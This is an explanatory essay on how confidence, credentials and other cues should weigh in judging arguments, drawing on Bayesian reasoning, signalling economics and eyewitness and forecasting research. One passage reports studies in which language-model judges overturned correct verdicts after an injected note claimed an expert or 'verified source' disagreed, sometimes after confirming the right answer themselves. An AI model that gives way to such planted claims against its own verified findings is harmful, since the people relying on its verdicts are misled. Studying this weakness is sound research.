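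Paul Alper asked the statistician Andrew Gelman whether it was anti-Bayesian to tell readers to judge a post on its merits, since an author's qualifications are prior information. In *When I said, "judge this post on its merits"*, Gelman (2023) replied that readers should judge the merits first and then combine that judgment with their opinion of him, without double-counting the prior. One of his readers described a case where the second step is unnecessary, saying that even Satan's authorship wouldn't matter if a post were self-contained and readers could verify everything in it.

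Some scientific journals build a similar order into peer review. *No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024) recommends *tiered review*, in which a reviewer evaluates a study's methods before seeing its data, so that liking or disliking the results can't affect the verdict on the methods. Editors can withhold authors' names in the same way. Tone is harder to withhold, since somebody would have to rewrite the argument neutrally without changing its content.

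### A novice between two experts

Many readers can hardly check an argument themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions in their field that could settle the matter. Much of what the experts say is *esoteric*, Goldman's term for statements whose truth the novice can't judge. The novice would also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports either conclusion.

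Goldman thinks the debate can still be informative. He distinguishes *direct* justification, in which a listener accepts the conclusion after assessing the premises and how well they support it, from *indirect* justification, in which the listener infers from the way someone argues that she is probably the better expert. Suppose one expert offers an apparent rebuttal whenever her opponent presents evidence, while her own evidence goes unanswered. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the pattern is some sign that she knows more, and so is more likely to be right. In terms of the source-reliability network, her performance is evidence about the source, and it bears on the claim only through the source.

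Goldman trusts a speaker's style much less than their pattern of rebuttals. Quick, smooth replies might show that the speaker has already thought through the objections, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who holds that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts. A pattern of rebuttals is harder to fake because the speaker at least has to come up with an answer each time, but faking it is still possible, since a novice who can't assess a rebuttal can't recognise an empty one.

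Counting the experts on each side can mislead too, and Goldman's proof of this uses the same conditional independence as Yudkowsky's argument. Let $X$ be one expert's belief in a claim $H$ and $Y$ a second expert's. The second opinion multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \neg H)}$$

If the second expert is a guru's blind follower, both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, whether the first expert is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time with a correct colleague and 40% of the time with a mistaken one, the ratio is 2.

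Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people can't now say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Even novices can therefore recognize the expertise of a forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right. They could also find out whether confidence or a title is a valid cue by looking at questions that have since been settled. Goldman admits that this doesn't help jurors, who have no opportunity to research the witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) challenges Goldman's project but agrees that novices have little prospect of settling the disputed issue themselves.

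### Letting the expert's verdict replace one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons for or against it, rather than add to them. According to Baril's review of the book, this deference is justified when people conscientiously judge that the resulting belief will survive their own later reflection better than one they work out for themselves. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

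In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a version of this view, using Yudkowsky's term to say that an expert's judgment "screens off" the layperson's own reasons. In his example, a pupil named Sara learns that, according to Einstein, two events need not be either simultaneous or not simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein has almost certainly considered that kind of experience already and weighed it better than she can. If she adds it to his verdict, she may count it twice, and whatever she does with it will only move her away from the better judgment. This holds only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacks, that he is speaking outside his field, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers.

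Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set aside all their own reasons can't reject an expert's absurd statements. A standard example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Grundmann replies that an expert's verdict replaces only reasons within the expert's field, so the patient may still use other knowledge, such as what other doctors say. A patient also needs no medical training to see that taking more than one pill a second is absurd. Grundmann accepts that his reply won't let people reject every absurd-sounding claim, and he thinks it shouldn't. He thinks a logic student should believe an instructor who says that an apparently invalid argument is valid.

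His reply works for the pills, but it makes the patient's defence depend on which subject a reason belongs to. The Bayesian answer is simpler. A wildly improbable statement lowers the listener's estimate of the speaker's reliability. Grundmann comes close to this when he allows that weak evidence of someone's expertise may only partly defeat a layperson's reasons.

Replacement also has an awkward result when the reader and the authority agree. A reader who has independently found a good fifth trial and then hears the same conclusion from the pharmacologist would have to stop relying on that trial. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that Zagzebski's thesis is especially problematic when a person and the authority already share a belief. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that neither adding an authority's reasons to our own nor replacing ours with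 them is always right.

Yudkowsky and Grundmann are less opposed than they look, because they describe different cases. Yudkowsky's reader has all the expert's evidence and weighs it at least as well, so the expert's opinion adds nothing. Grundmann describes the reverse case, in which the reader's opinion adds nothing. Usually the expert knows things the reader doesn't, and the reader has checked something that the expert's opinion doesn't already reflect, so both should count.

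### What an experiment has to find

Researchers who study these cues usually hold the content of an argument fixed, change the cue and see whether the verdict changes. Ballantyne and Celniker describe one such field experiment by Huber and colleagues. Reviewers were more likely to recommend accepting a manuscript when they saw a Nobel laureate's name on it than when they saw a little-known name or none. This effect is not necessarily a bias, though it is easy to see it as one. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) similarly summarises much research on language models as showing that they respond to cues that "carry no evidential weight".

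But a judge who follows Bayes' rule may also change its verdict, as in the first drug-notes example, where the correct odds were 6:1 after one note and 1:1 after the other. To show a bias, researchers must also show that the shift persists when the judge can verify the answer, that it doesn't depend on how valid the cue is, that it remains after the judge is told the cue is uninformative, or that the judge counts the cue twice.

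Once a check has settled whether a claim is true, the speaker's confidence or authority should carry no further weight. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, language-model judges had tools for inspecting whether another AI system had completed a task. The researchers added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the one the judge had given without the note. The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived intact and then failed the work anyway. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge had investigated and stated the right conclusion in its own words before deferring to the note.

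This is good evidence of bias where the tools settle the question, but deferring can be right where they don't. For example, a judge who is 90% sure after its own check and then hears the opposite from an expert who is right 95% of the time should become only about 32% sure. The note had less effect on software tasks with tests that the judge could run, as one would expect if authority stops mattering once the judge can check the answer, although the researchers did not directly measure how verifiable each kind of task was. The Claude models reversed more often the longer they investigated, which may reflect bias or may only mean that harder cases take longer. Kumar and Chopra found that a note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer reversed 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. Their result is weaker evidence of bias, since a model can answer correctly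 once without having verified the answer.

If a judge is making an inference, cues that are more valid should move it further. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave eleven language models mathematical, legal and medical questions with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise. Misleading endorsements did more harm when the endorser was more expert, and they made the models more confident in wrong answers. Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias. But a judge who expects experts to be right more often would behave the same way, so the effect of expertise is, if anything, evidence that the models were making a rational inference. A shift larger than real experts' accuracy warrants would be evidence of bias.

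Ballantyne and Celniker describe another study, in which reviewers do worse on this test. The reviewers assessed talks and posters for a conference on judgment and decision making. Those who saw the authors' names favoured senior coauthors and disfavoured Asian authors, but their ratings predicted expert-rated quality, attendance and later publication no better than those of reviewers who saw no names. Ballantyne and Celniker grant that names could help, for instance if 95% of an author's past papers were good and the reviewer's own judgment was less reliable than that. But they doubt that reviewers can recognise such cases, partly because an author's public record leaves out the papers that journals rejected.

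Researchers can also set the cue's validity themselves and tell the reader. If they assign signatures to the drug notes by coin toss and explain this, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 1, and both notes should leave the reader at 67%. A reader who still reaches 86% on the signed note is treating the signature as if its ratio were 3. Two of the small language models that Guo and colleagues tested failed a test of this kind. The test works only if the reader believes the explanation. Explaining after the reader has finished the note may be too late, because the signature may already have made the reader check the argument less carefully, and discounting the signature afterward doesn't redo that check.

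Researchers can test for double counting by varying when readers learn that the author sounded confident. One group checks a neutral version of each argument and learns about the confident tone only afterwards, while another group reads the confident version from the start. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order. In the earlier example, readers who see the neutral version first should end up, on average, 46% sure of the confident arguments that are wrong. Readers who check less strictly because of the tone, without knowing it, end up 64% sure of them. A gap like this shows that the tone has changed the check, but it doesn't show that readers have counted the tone twice, because careful readers might realise that their check has loosened and trust it less. Researchers would also have to compare how sure readers are of the confident arguments they accept with how often those arguments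 are right. In the example, the readers who don't know their check has loosened are 89% sure, and 81% of the arguments are right.

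## What happens to a cue when speakers have something to gain

A reader can count how often signed drug notes turn out to be right. But the writers can also learn that readers trust signatures, and those who want readers to agree can get their notes signed. Whether the cue stays reliable depends on what the speakers want and what they must give up to use it.

### When speaker and listener want the same thing

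Thomas and McFadyen (1995) argued mathematically for deferring to confident people, a practice they called the *confidence heuristic*. Their argument concerns two people who want the same outcome but know different amounts about how to reach it. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both candidates and much preferred one. Ben knows nothing useful, so he does well to take Ava's confidence as a sign of knowledge and go along with her.

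The argument assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, which Thomas and McFadyen regarded as a social norm, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen proved that pairs who behave this way reliably reach the best joint decision. Pulford and colleagues later found in three experiments that pairs with shared interests mostly do behave this way.

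A numerical example shows why following the surer person works. Suppose Ava's information picks out the better restaurant 90% of the time and Ben's 60%, independently of each other. Ava is right and Ben wrong in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, and Ben is right and Ava wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%, so when they disagree the odds are 6:1 in Ava's favour. If they always follow her, they eat at the better restaurant 90% of the time, and no other rule based on their two opinions does better. Ben has no reason to bluff, because if he sounded surer than Ava, they would follow him and his own chance of eating at the better restaurant would drop to 60%. Shared interests remove the motive to fake confidence, but they don't prevent honest mistakes. If Ben sincerely overrates his information and so sounds surer than Ava, the pair will still follow him.

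Pulford and colleagues point out that none of this covers a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car is good for another five years. The dealer knows more than the customer, just as Ava knows more than Ben, but he wants the sale whatever the car's condition. If customers trusted a confident tone, he would use it for every car, and the tone's likelihood ratio would be 1.

Speakers with something to gain sometimes do better by sounding less sure than they are. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had people state how confident they were about their scores on an IQ test before a contest that the higher scorer would win. Men overstated their confidence when they stood to gain from keeping a rival out of the contest, and both men and women understated it when they stood to gain from the rival entering.

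In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) had pairs of students judge which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. On each trial one student had much better information. Each student won £30 if both chose correctly, but a student who alone was right won £60 and the other won £10 or nothing. The better-informed student opened with a lie on only 6% of trials but held back the right answer at first on 31%, which is a way to look unsure. Holding back alone probably deceived few people, since 78% of partners chose correctly when the informed student held back and then gave the right answer, against 80% when they gave it straight away. Lies worked much better, with only 19% of partners choosing correctly when the informed student lied and stuck to it. A fifth of the students who heard an honest answer at the start rejected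 it and lost money.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it is free to send, whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such messages can carry between people whose interests partly conflict, and Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) give a simple version in *Bayesian Bullshit*. A speaker knows a quantity $\theta$, such as how good a drug is, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action, such as how readily to prescribe the drug, that is as close to $\theta$ as possible. The speaker wants the action to be $\theta + b$, and both know the bias $b$.

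Exact figures can't survive here. If the listener took them at face value, a speaker with a bias of 0.10 who knew that $\theta$ was 0.30 would report 0.40. The listener would start subtracting 0.10, and the speaker would add more. But a vague message can survive. Suppose the speaker says "low" when $\theta$ is below some threshold $t$ and "high" when it is above. The listener's best response is the middle of the range, which is $t/2$ after "low" and $(1+t)/2$ after "high". For the speaker to use the threshold honestly, someone exactly on it must have no preference between the two messages, so the action that speaker wants must lie halfway between the two responses:

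$$t + b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac{1+t}{2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of 0.10, the threshold is 0.30, and the listener chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". The listener's average squared error falls from 0.083 without any message to 0.031. With a bias of 0.25, the threshold reaches 0, so the speaker always says "high". Speakers with smaller biases can use finer categories than "low" and "high". The size of the conflict of interest also controls how much the speaker reveals in the model of *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024).

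The car dealer's interests differ far too much from the buyer's for talk to help. *Influence Motivated Communication* (Mutluer, 2025) shows that cheap talk from an expert who wants only the sale doesn't change the buyer's decision, because the expert would always switch to whichever message sells best.

A cue can stay informative despite such a conflict, but only if speakers who are wrong expect to lose more by using it than speakers who are right, by enough to outweigh what they gain. Suppose a drug company pays a pharmacologist $5,000 for each note she signs. She can tell safe drugs from dangerous ones, and she would lose $500,000 in future work if people found out she had vouched for a dangerous one. If people find out 2% of the time, signing for a dangerous drug costs her $10,000 on average, so she signs only for safe ones and her signature is excellent evidence. If they find out 0.5%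 of the time, the average cost is $2,500, so she signs for every drug and her signature is no evidence of safety. Printing every note on expensive paper wouldn't make the notes informative either, because the company would pay the same for safe drugs as for dangerous ones.

A cue can remain partly informative when some speakers fake it. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a model from biology in which males display to females and displaying is a greater burden for low-quality males. A female gets a payoff of 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from refusing. In one equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behavior alone, all the high-quality males display and some low-quality males do too. Given these payoffs, females are willing to accept displaying males only if at least half of them are high quality, so the fakes can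 increase until they make up half of the displaying males. If 30 males in 100 are high quality, 30 of the other 70 will fake the display. Seeing a male display then raises the chance that he is high quality from 30% to 50%.

### How opportunists dilute a cue

Most writers can easily sound confident, so it matters how quickly a cue becomes less informative when people start to fake it. Suppose, for illustration, that honest speakers are right half the time and sound confident about 80% of their right claims and 30% of their wrong ones, as in the earlier example of a reader who checks arguments. The ratio of these rates is 2.67, and a confident claim is 73% likely to be right.

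Suppose that half of all speakers are opportunists who sound confident about everything. If they are right as often as the honest speakers, a confident tone accompanies 90% of right claims and 65% of wrong ones. The ratio falls to 0.90/0.65, or 1.38, and a confident claim is 58% likely to be right. If the opportunists are always wrong, the chance that a confident claim is right drops to about 26%. Most of that drop comes from the lower share of right claims overall, now 25%, rather than from tone.

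| Who is speaking | Share of all claims that are right | Likelihood ratio of a confident tone | Chance that a confident claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest speakers only | 50% | 2.67 | 73% |
| Half always sound confident and are right as often as the rest | 50% | 1.38 | 58% |
| Half always sound confident and are always wrong | 25% | 1.04 | 26% |

A judge who keeps the old weight and the old starting point of 50% will be 73% sure of a confident claim in every row. That is 15 points too high in the second population and 47 points too high in the third. In the third population, learning that only a quarter of claims are right would only partly correct the error. A judge who started from 25% but still used a ratio of 2.67 would be 47% sure, nearly twice as sure as they should be.

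Even a few opportunists make confidence a weaker cue. If a share $s$ of speakers always sound confident and are right as often as the rest, the likelihood ratio for confidence is $(0.8 + 0.2s)/(0.3 + 0.7s)$, so one such speaker in ten lowers it from 2.67 to 2.2. Hedging stays equally informative. A hedged claim is right 22% of the time in all three populations, because only honest speakers hedge.

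A judging rule is *exploitable* if a speaker who knows or learns it can use it to get false claims accepted. "Believe confident claims" is accurate in the first population but exploitable, because anyone can easily adopt a confident tone. The rule's accuracy attracts opportunists, so past success doesn't guarantee that it will keep working once speakers discover it.

Opportunists can also change how the honest speakers talk. Srivastava and colleagues add to the cheap-talk model a speaker who knows nothing about $\theta$ and simply wants the highest action possible. They call this person a bullshitter, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of people who neither know nor care about the truth. This speaker always says "high", so the listener discounts the word. With a bias of 0.10 and half the speakers uninformed, solving the equations gives a threshold of about 0.23 instead of 0.30,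 and the listener who hears "high" chooses about 0.55 instead of 0.65. Informed speakers now say "high" in some cases where they used to say "low", because the listener no longer responds to it with as high an action. The listener is worse off both because uninformed speakers add noise and because informed speakers react to the discounting.

Srivastava and colleagues find that the effect of bullshit on listeners depends on which action the bullshitters want, whereas Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies. If bullshitters want the lowest action, listeners have reason to distrust the message "low", and informed speakers raise the threshold they use to choose between the two messages. This can move the threshold closer to the middle of the range, where the messages are most informative, and the listener can end up better off than if every speaker were informed.

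### Steering a judge who reasons correctly

The judge who keeps an outdated weight is making a mistake that better information would fix. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a self-interested speaker can also sway someone who makes no reasoning mistakes. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The courtroom judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of error equally. She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

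The prosecutor must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he decides what kind of investigation to run, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. In the model, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. If he presents nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30 guilty ones. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Any defendant it implicates is 50% likely to be guilty, and the model assumes that the judge convicts when the chances are equal. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

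Her arithmetic is correct. A finding of guilt has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which takes her from odds of 3:7 to 1:1. Bayes' rule also requires her beliefs to average out at the 30% she started with, and they do, since she ends up at 50% in 60 cases out of 100 and at zero in the other 40. The prosecutor benefits because he needs only to bring her to 50%, so he can include as many innocent people among those found guilty as possible without her belief falling below that. Half the people found guilty are innocent, the same as the proportion of fakes among the displaying males, because the females also need even odds to accept.

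A person can therefore be steered without reasoning badly. The judge decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, and no other response to this evidence would do better. Yet the prosecutor exploits her rule to make her convict 30 innocent people. Ignoring cues such as his manner and reputation would not help her, because he steers her entirely through content.

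She could do better by promising, before the investigation starts, to convict only when she is at least 90% sure. If the prosecutor believed her, his best investigation would implicate the 30 guilty defendants and only about 3 innocent ones, and she would be right in about 97 cases out of 100. But keeping the promise could mean acquitting someone she thought 70% likely to be guilty.

The prosecutor's success depends on his having to report the results honestly, and most speakers don't have to. Mutluer shows that wanting to be followed can have the same effect as this obligation. In this model, an expert reviews a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The expert gains from a sale and also whenever the buyer's decision agrees with the review. The buyer has her own opinion, which we can suppose is right 75% of the time. As long as the expert values a sale less than three times as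 much as being followed, there is an equilibrium in which the expert praises every good product and one in three bad ones. An expert who cared only about sales but could commit to a reviewing policy in advance would do the same. Even this biased review raises the share of the buyer's decisions that are right from 75% to 83%. But she gains nothing if the expert can see her opinion first, because the expert will then just repeat it.

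### What a speaker leaves out

A speaker can mislead with only true statements by choosing which ones to make. Suppose each trial of a dangerous drug has a 50% chance of revealing its side effects, and trials of safe drugs are always clean. If a company runs three trials and reports three clean results, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety is $1/0.5^3 = 8$. If it runs ten trials and reports only three clean ones, the ratio is about 1.06, because 94.5% of dangerous drugs would also produce at least three clean results in ten trials. The two reports could be identical, and a reader who checked every trial in the second would find no errors. The reader would learn far more by asking how many trials the company ran.

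*Vigilance* means adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's competence and motives. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) compare simulated listeners with and without it. Listeners who assume the speaker means to inform them learn quickly from helpful speakers, but speakers who want to persuade them easily mislead them. Vigilant listeners consider what else the speaker could have said, and they infer the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only want to persuade. They also learn more slowly, which is a disadvantage when the speaker is honest.

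Vigilance can also make people doubt a claim because of an argument for it. Psychologists have found that weak evidence for a claim sometimes lowers people's belief in it, an outcome called the *weak evidence effect*. A juror who hears a prosecutor offer one circumstantial witness may become more inclined to acquit. As with James's reference letter, the reason may be that a prosecutor with better evidence would presumably have used it.

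Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this explanation with a game. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge. A contestant can see them, may show the judge one, and wins if the judge decides that their average length is above 5 inches. Suppose the judge sees a 6-inch stick. If all lengths are equally likely and the contestant picked the stick at random, the judge should expect the other four to average 5 inches and all five to average 5.2, so the stick is evidence that the average is above 5. If the contestant picked the longest stick, the other four are between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5. All five should then average about 4, so the same stick is evidence that the average is below 5.

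In their model, the listener assumes that the speaker shows a piece of evidence $u$ with probability proportional to $L_0(u)^{\beta}$, where $L_0(u)$ is how strongly someone who took $u$ at face value would believe the speaker's conclusion, and $\beta$ is how hard the speaker is trying to persuade. At $\beta = 0$ the speaker chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the speaker nearly always shows the strongest piece available. The listener then applies Bayes' rule with these probabilities, so a weak piece from a determined persuader suggests that there was nothing better.

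Barnett and colleagues first asked 723 people which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then had them act as the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing weak evidence, this group put their belief in the contestant's side at 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the others put it at 50.1. This fits the theory well, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups, which may have differed in attention or motivation. The model also fitted the answers only slightly better than a rival in which people treat any evidence below a certain strength as negative. Barnett and colleagues add that a more sophisticated speaker might avoid the strongest evidence to look neutral, and a listener who expected that would have to reason differently.

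The same reasoning applies to missing cues. A large company could easily pay a pharmacologist to sign its drug note, so if the note is unsigned, the reader has some reason to wonder whether pharmacologists refused. The reader has no such reason when a student's note is unsigned.

### Fixing the weight in advance

A judge who deals with many speakers over time has another problem, because the weight she gives a cue changes how they behave. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses the problem with a model in which people differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody rewarded it, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can go beyond it.

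Consider a foundation that scores research proposals and looks at how confident they sound. Let $\eta$ be the confidence that a writer would naturally express, which we can suppose reflects the quality of the project, and let $\gamma$ be the writer's gaming ability. The foundation gives the tone a weight of $\beta$, so that its score is $\beta x$ plus a constant, where $x$ is the confidence that it observes. Writers respond by inflating their tone:

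$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here $m$ is how easy the tone is to manipulate in general. As the stakes or the weight increases, $x$ becomes a better measure of who is good at inflating and a worse measure of who has a good project. This happens because writers differ in how much they inflate. If they all inflated equally, the foundation could subtract the same amount from everyone.

In a second paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik work out what weight the foundation should choose. In their simplest case, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and $m$ is 1. When writers are responding to a weight of $\beta$, the best weight is $1/(1+\beta^2)$. The average squared error of scores that use the weight $\beta$ is $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$.

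| Weight the foundation gives to tone | Average squared error of its scores | Best weight, given how writers now behave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A foundation that has never used tone to score proposals finds that tone tracks quality perfectly and gives it a weight of 1. Writers then inflate their tone so much that the scores are no better than giving every proposal the same average mark. The foundation measures again and lowers the weight to 0.5. Writers inflate less, and the foundation raises the weight to 0.8. If it keeps adjusting, the weight settles at about 0.68, where it matches the cue's current validity.

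The foundation does better with a weight of 0.59 than with 0.68. Since 0.68 is already the best use of the tone as it stands, a slightly lower weight loses almost no information. It also leads writers to inflate their tone less, which makes the tone more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss. So a judge who can fix her rule in advance should give a gameable cue less weight than its current validity suggests. The rule is hard to stick to, because at 0.59 the foundation will see from its own data that 0.74 would fit the current proposals better, and if it switches, the writers will start inflating again.

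Frankel and Kartik prove that, contrary to the irrelevance view, the best weight on the cue in this model is always above zero, although it approaches zero as the cue gets easier to manipulate. They assume that scores depend linearly on tone, and they describe the result as qualitative, not as a recipe for any particular case.

The advice also applies only to a judge with enough influence that speakers adapt to her. No writer will change their tone for one reader of drug notes, so that reader should weight the cue by its current validity. Competition makes it hard for even large institutions to underuse a cue. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses out to banks that don't, and Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to step in. A language model that developers use to grade and train other models is closer to the foundation's position, because the weight it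 gives a cue shapes the answers it will later grade.

The foundation may sometimes do best to give tone more weight than its current validity suggests. It might value the ability to game tone, for example because people who can write a convincing proposal will also explain their results well. Or it might want to encourage applicants to work on their tone, as a teacher encourages careful writing by giving marks for it.

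Most judges can use several features, and Frankel and Kartik recommend reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. In their example, if the length of someone's credit history is harder to manipulate than how much of their credit limit they are using now, lenders should rely relatively more on the history and less on current use. For arguments, this favours a record of past predictions, which the speaker can't improve quickly, over a confident tone.

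## How well confidence and careful writing track correctness outside the laboratory

Most of the likelihood ratios so far were invented for illustration. In a few fields, people eventually learn which claims were right, so researchers can measure how well confidence, credentials or careful writing predicted correctness.

### Eyewitnesses

Witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police lineup all make the same claim ("that's him"), but some sound much surer than others. Many American courts now tell jurors to give little weight to how sure a witness sounds. In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court told judges to stop inviting jurors to consider a witness's certainty, because research showed no correlation between certainty and accuracy.

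Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, think the courts have misread that research. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a video of a staged crime and then look at photos of one suspect and several "fillers", people known to be innocent. The culprit usually appears in half of the lineups. In the 15 such experiments that Wixted and Wells analyzed, when witnesses picked the suspect, he was guilty 63.7% of the time if they rated their confidence between 0 and 20 out of 100, and 97.1% of the time if they rated it between 90 and 100.

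Since about half of the suspects were guilty, we can calculate the likelihood ratios directly from these figures. The ratio is 97.1/2.9, or about 33, for a very confident identification and about 1.8 for a very unsure one. The same statement therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by a factor roughly 19 times as large when it comes from a very confident witness.

The courts got the opposite impression partly from the statistic that researchers used to report. In three older experiments that Wixted and Wells could reanalyse, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.37, so confidence accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Yet accuracy in those experiments rose from 61% at the lowest confidence level to 97% at the highest. A juror wants to know how often witnesses as confident as the one testifying are right, which a correlation coefficient doesn't measure.

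Police departments can't check who was guilty, so the evidence from real cases is indirect. In a Houston study of 348 lineups, very confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so if witnesses who err pick at random, 17 wrong picks of fillers imply about three wrong picks of suspects. About 69 of the 72 suspect picks were therefore correct, or 96%. In a smaller study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, witnesses who made a quick and completely certain choice among strangers picked the suspect 25 times out of 26, when guessing would have produced about four.

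How well a witness's confidence tracks accuracy depends on how the police run the lineup. The suspect must not stand out, the officer in charge must not know which photo is the suspect's, and the witness must state their confidence immediately. In one experiment, the innocent suspect's photo was a lightly altered photo of the culprit, and highly confident witnesses who picked the suspect were right only about 70% of the time, or about 2.3 correct picks for each wrong one.

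Suppose a juror believes that 35% of suspects in lineups are guilty, as the Houston data suggest. With a likelihood ratio of 33, a confident identification should make the juror 95% sure that the suspect is guilty. If the lineup has a near-twin in it, the juror should be only 56% sure. The share of guilty suspects could also be lower than 35% where police put people in lineups without evidence, and in a national survey, more than a third of American investigators thought they needed none. If only one suspect in twenty is guilty, even a confident identification from a fair lineup should leave the juror just 64% sure.

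Confidence also changes after the first identification. When Jennifer Thompson first saw Ronald Cotton's photo, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said "I think this is the guy". The police told her she had done well, and her confidence grew. In 1985 she told a court that she was sure Cotton had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined DNA exonerations that involved mistaken witnesses and found that all the witnesses had been confident at trial, although most had been unsure at first. His cases include only mistaken witnesses, so they can't give a likelihood ratio for confidence at trial. But if police encouragement makes right and wrong witnesses equally sure by the trial, the ratio will be close to 1.

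Mickes, Clark and Gronlund think Wixted and Wells are too strict about when confidence is informative. They argue that it is informative even when the lineup is flawed, and that it may tell a jury more than the quality of the lineup does (Association for Psychological Science, *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*). The data partly support them, since very confident witnesses were still right 88% of the time in some unfair lineups, but the near-twin experiment is a reason for caution.

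### Forecasters

Television pundits, unlike most eyewitnesses, have a reason to sound surer than they are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some 20 years collecting predictions about world events from 284 experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The Journal of Accountancy puts the number of forecasts at 82,361. According to Marquette Law School, having a doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information made almost no difference to an expert's accuracy. The only consistent predictor was fame, and the famous experts did worse. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand as saying that the more self-confident experts were also less accurate.

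None of these summaries gives the size of the relation, so we know only that the likelihood ratio for fame was below 1. Tetlock's explanation is that producers and reporters look for guests who make strong, simple points. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that an expert who wants attention should be "strident" and claim to know more than they do. If he is right, the media choose people for a trait that goes with bad forecasting, and a pundit's fame is a sign of worse forecasting, not the sign of quality that some viewers take it for.

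*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examines 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports that used words such as "likely". After translating the words into numbers, the researchers found that the forecasts were very well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. Readers of these reports should take the hedges seriously and treat "likely" as slightly stronger than it sounds. Part of the reason for the good calibration may be that intelligence analysts, unlike media commentators, don't need a producer to invite them back.

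Credentials are also a better guide to accuracy on some questions than on others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject.

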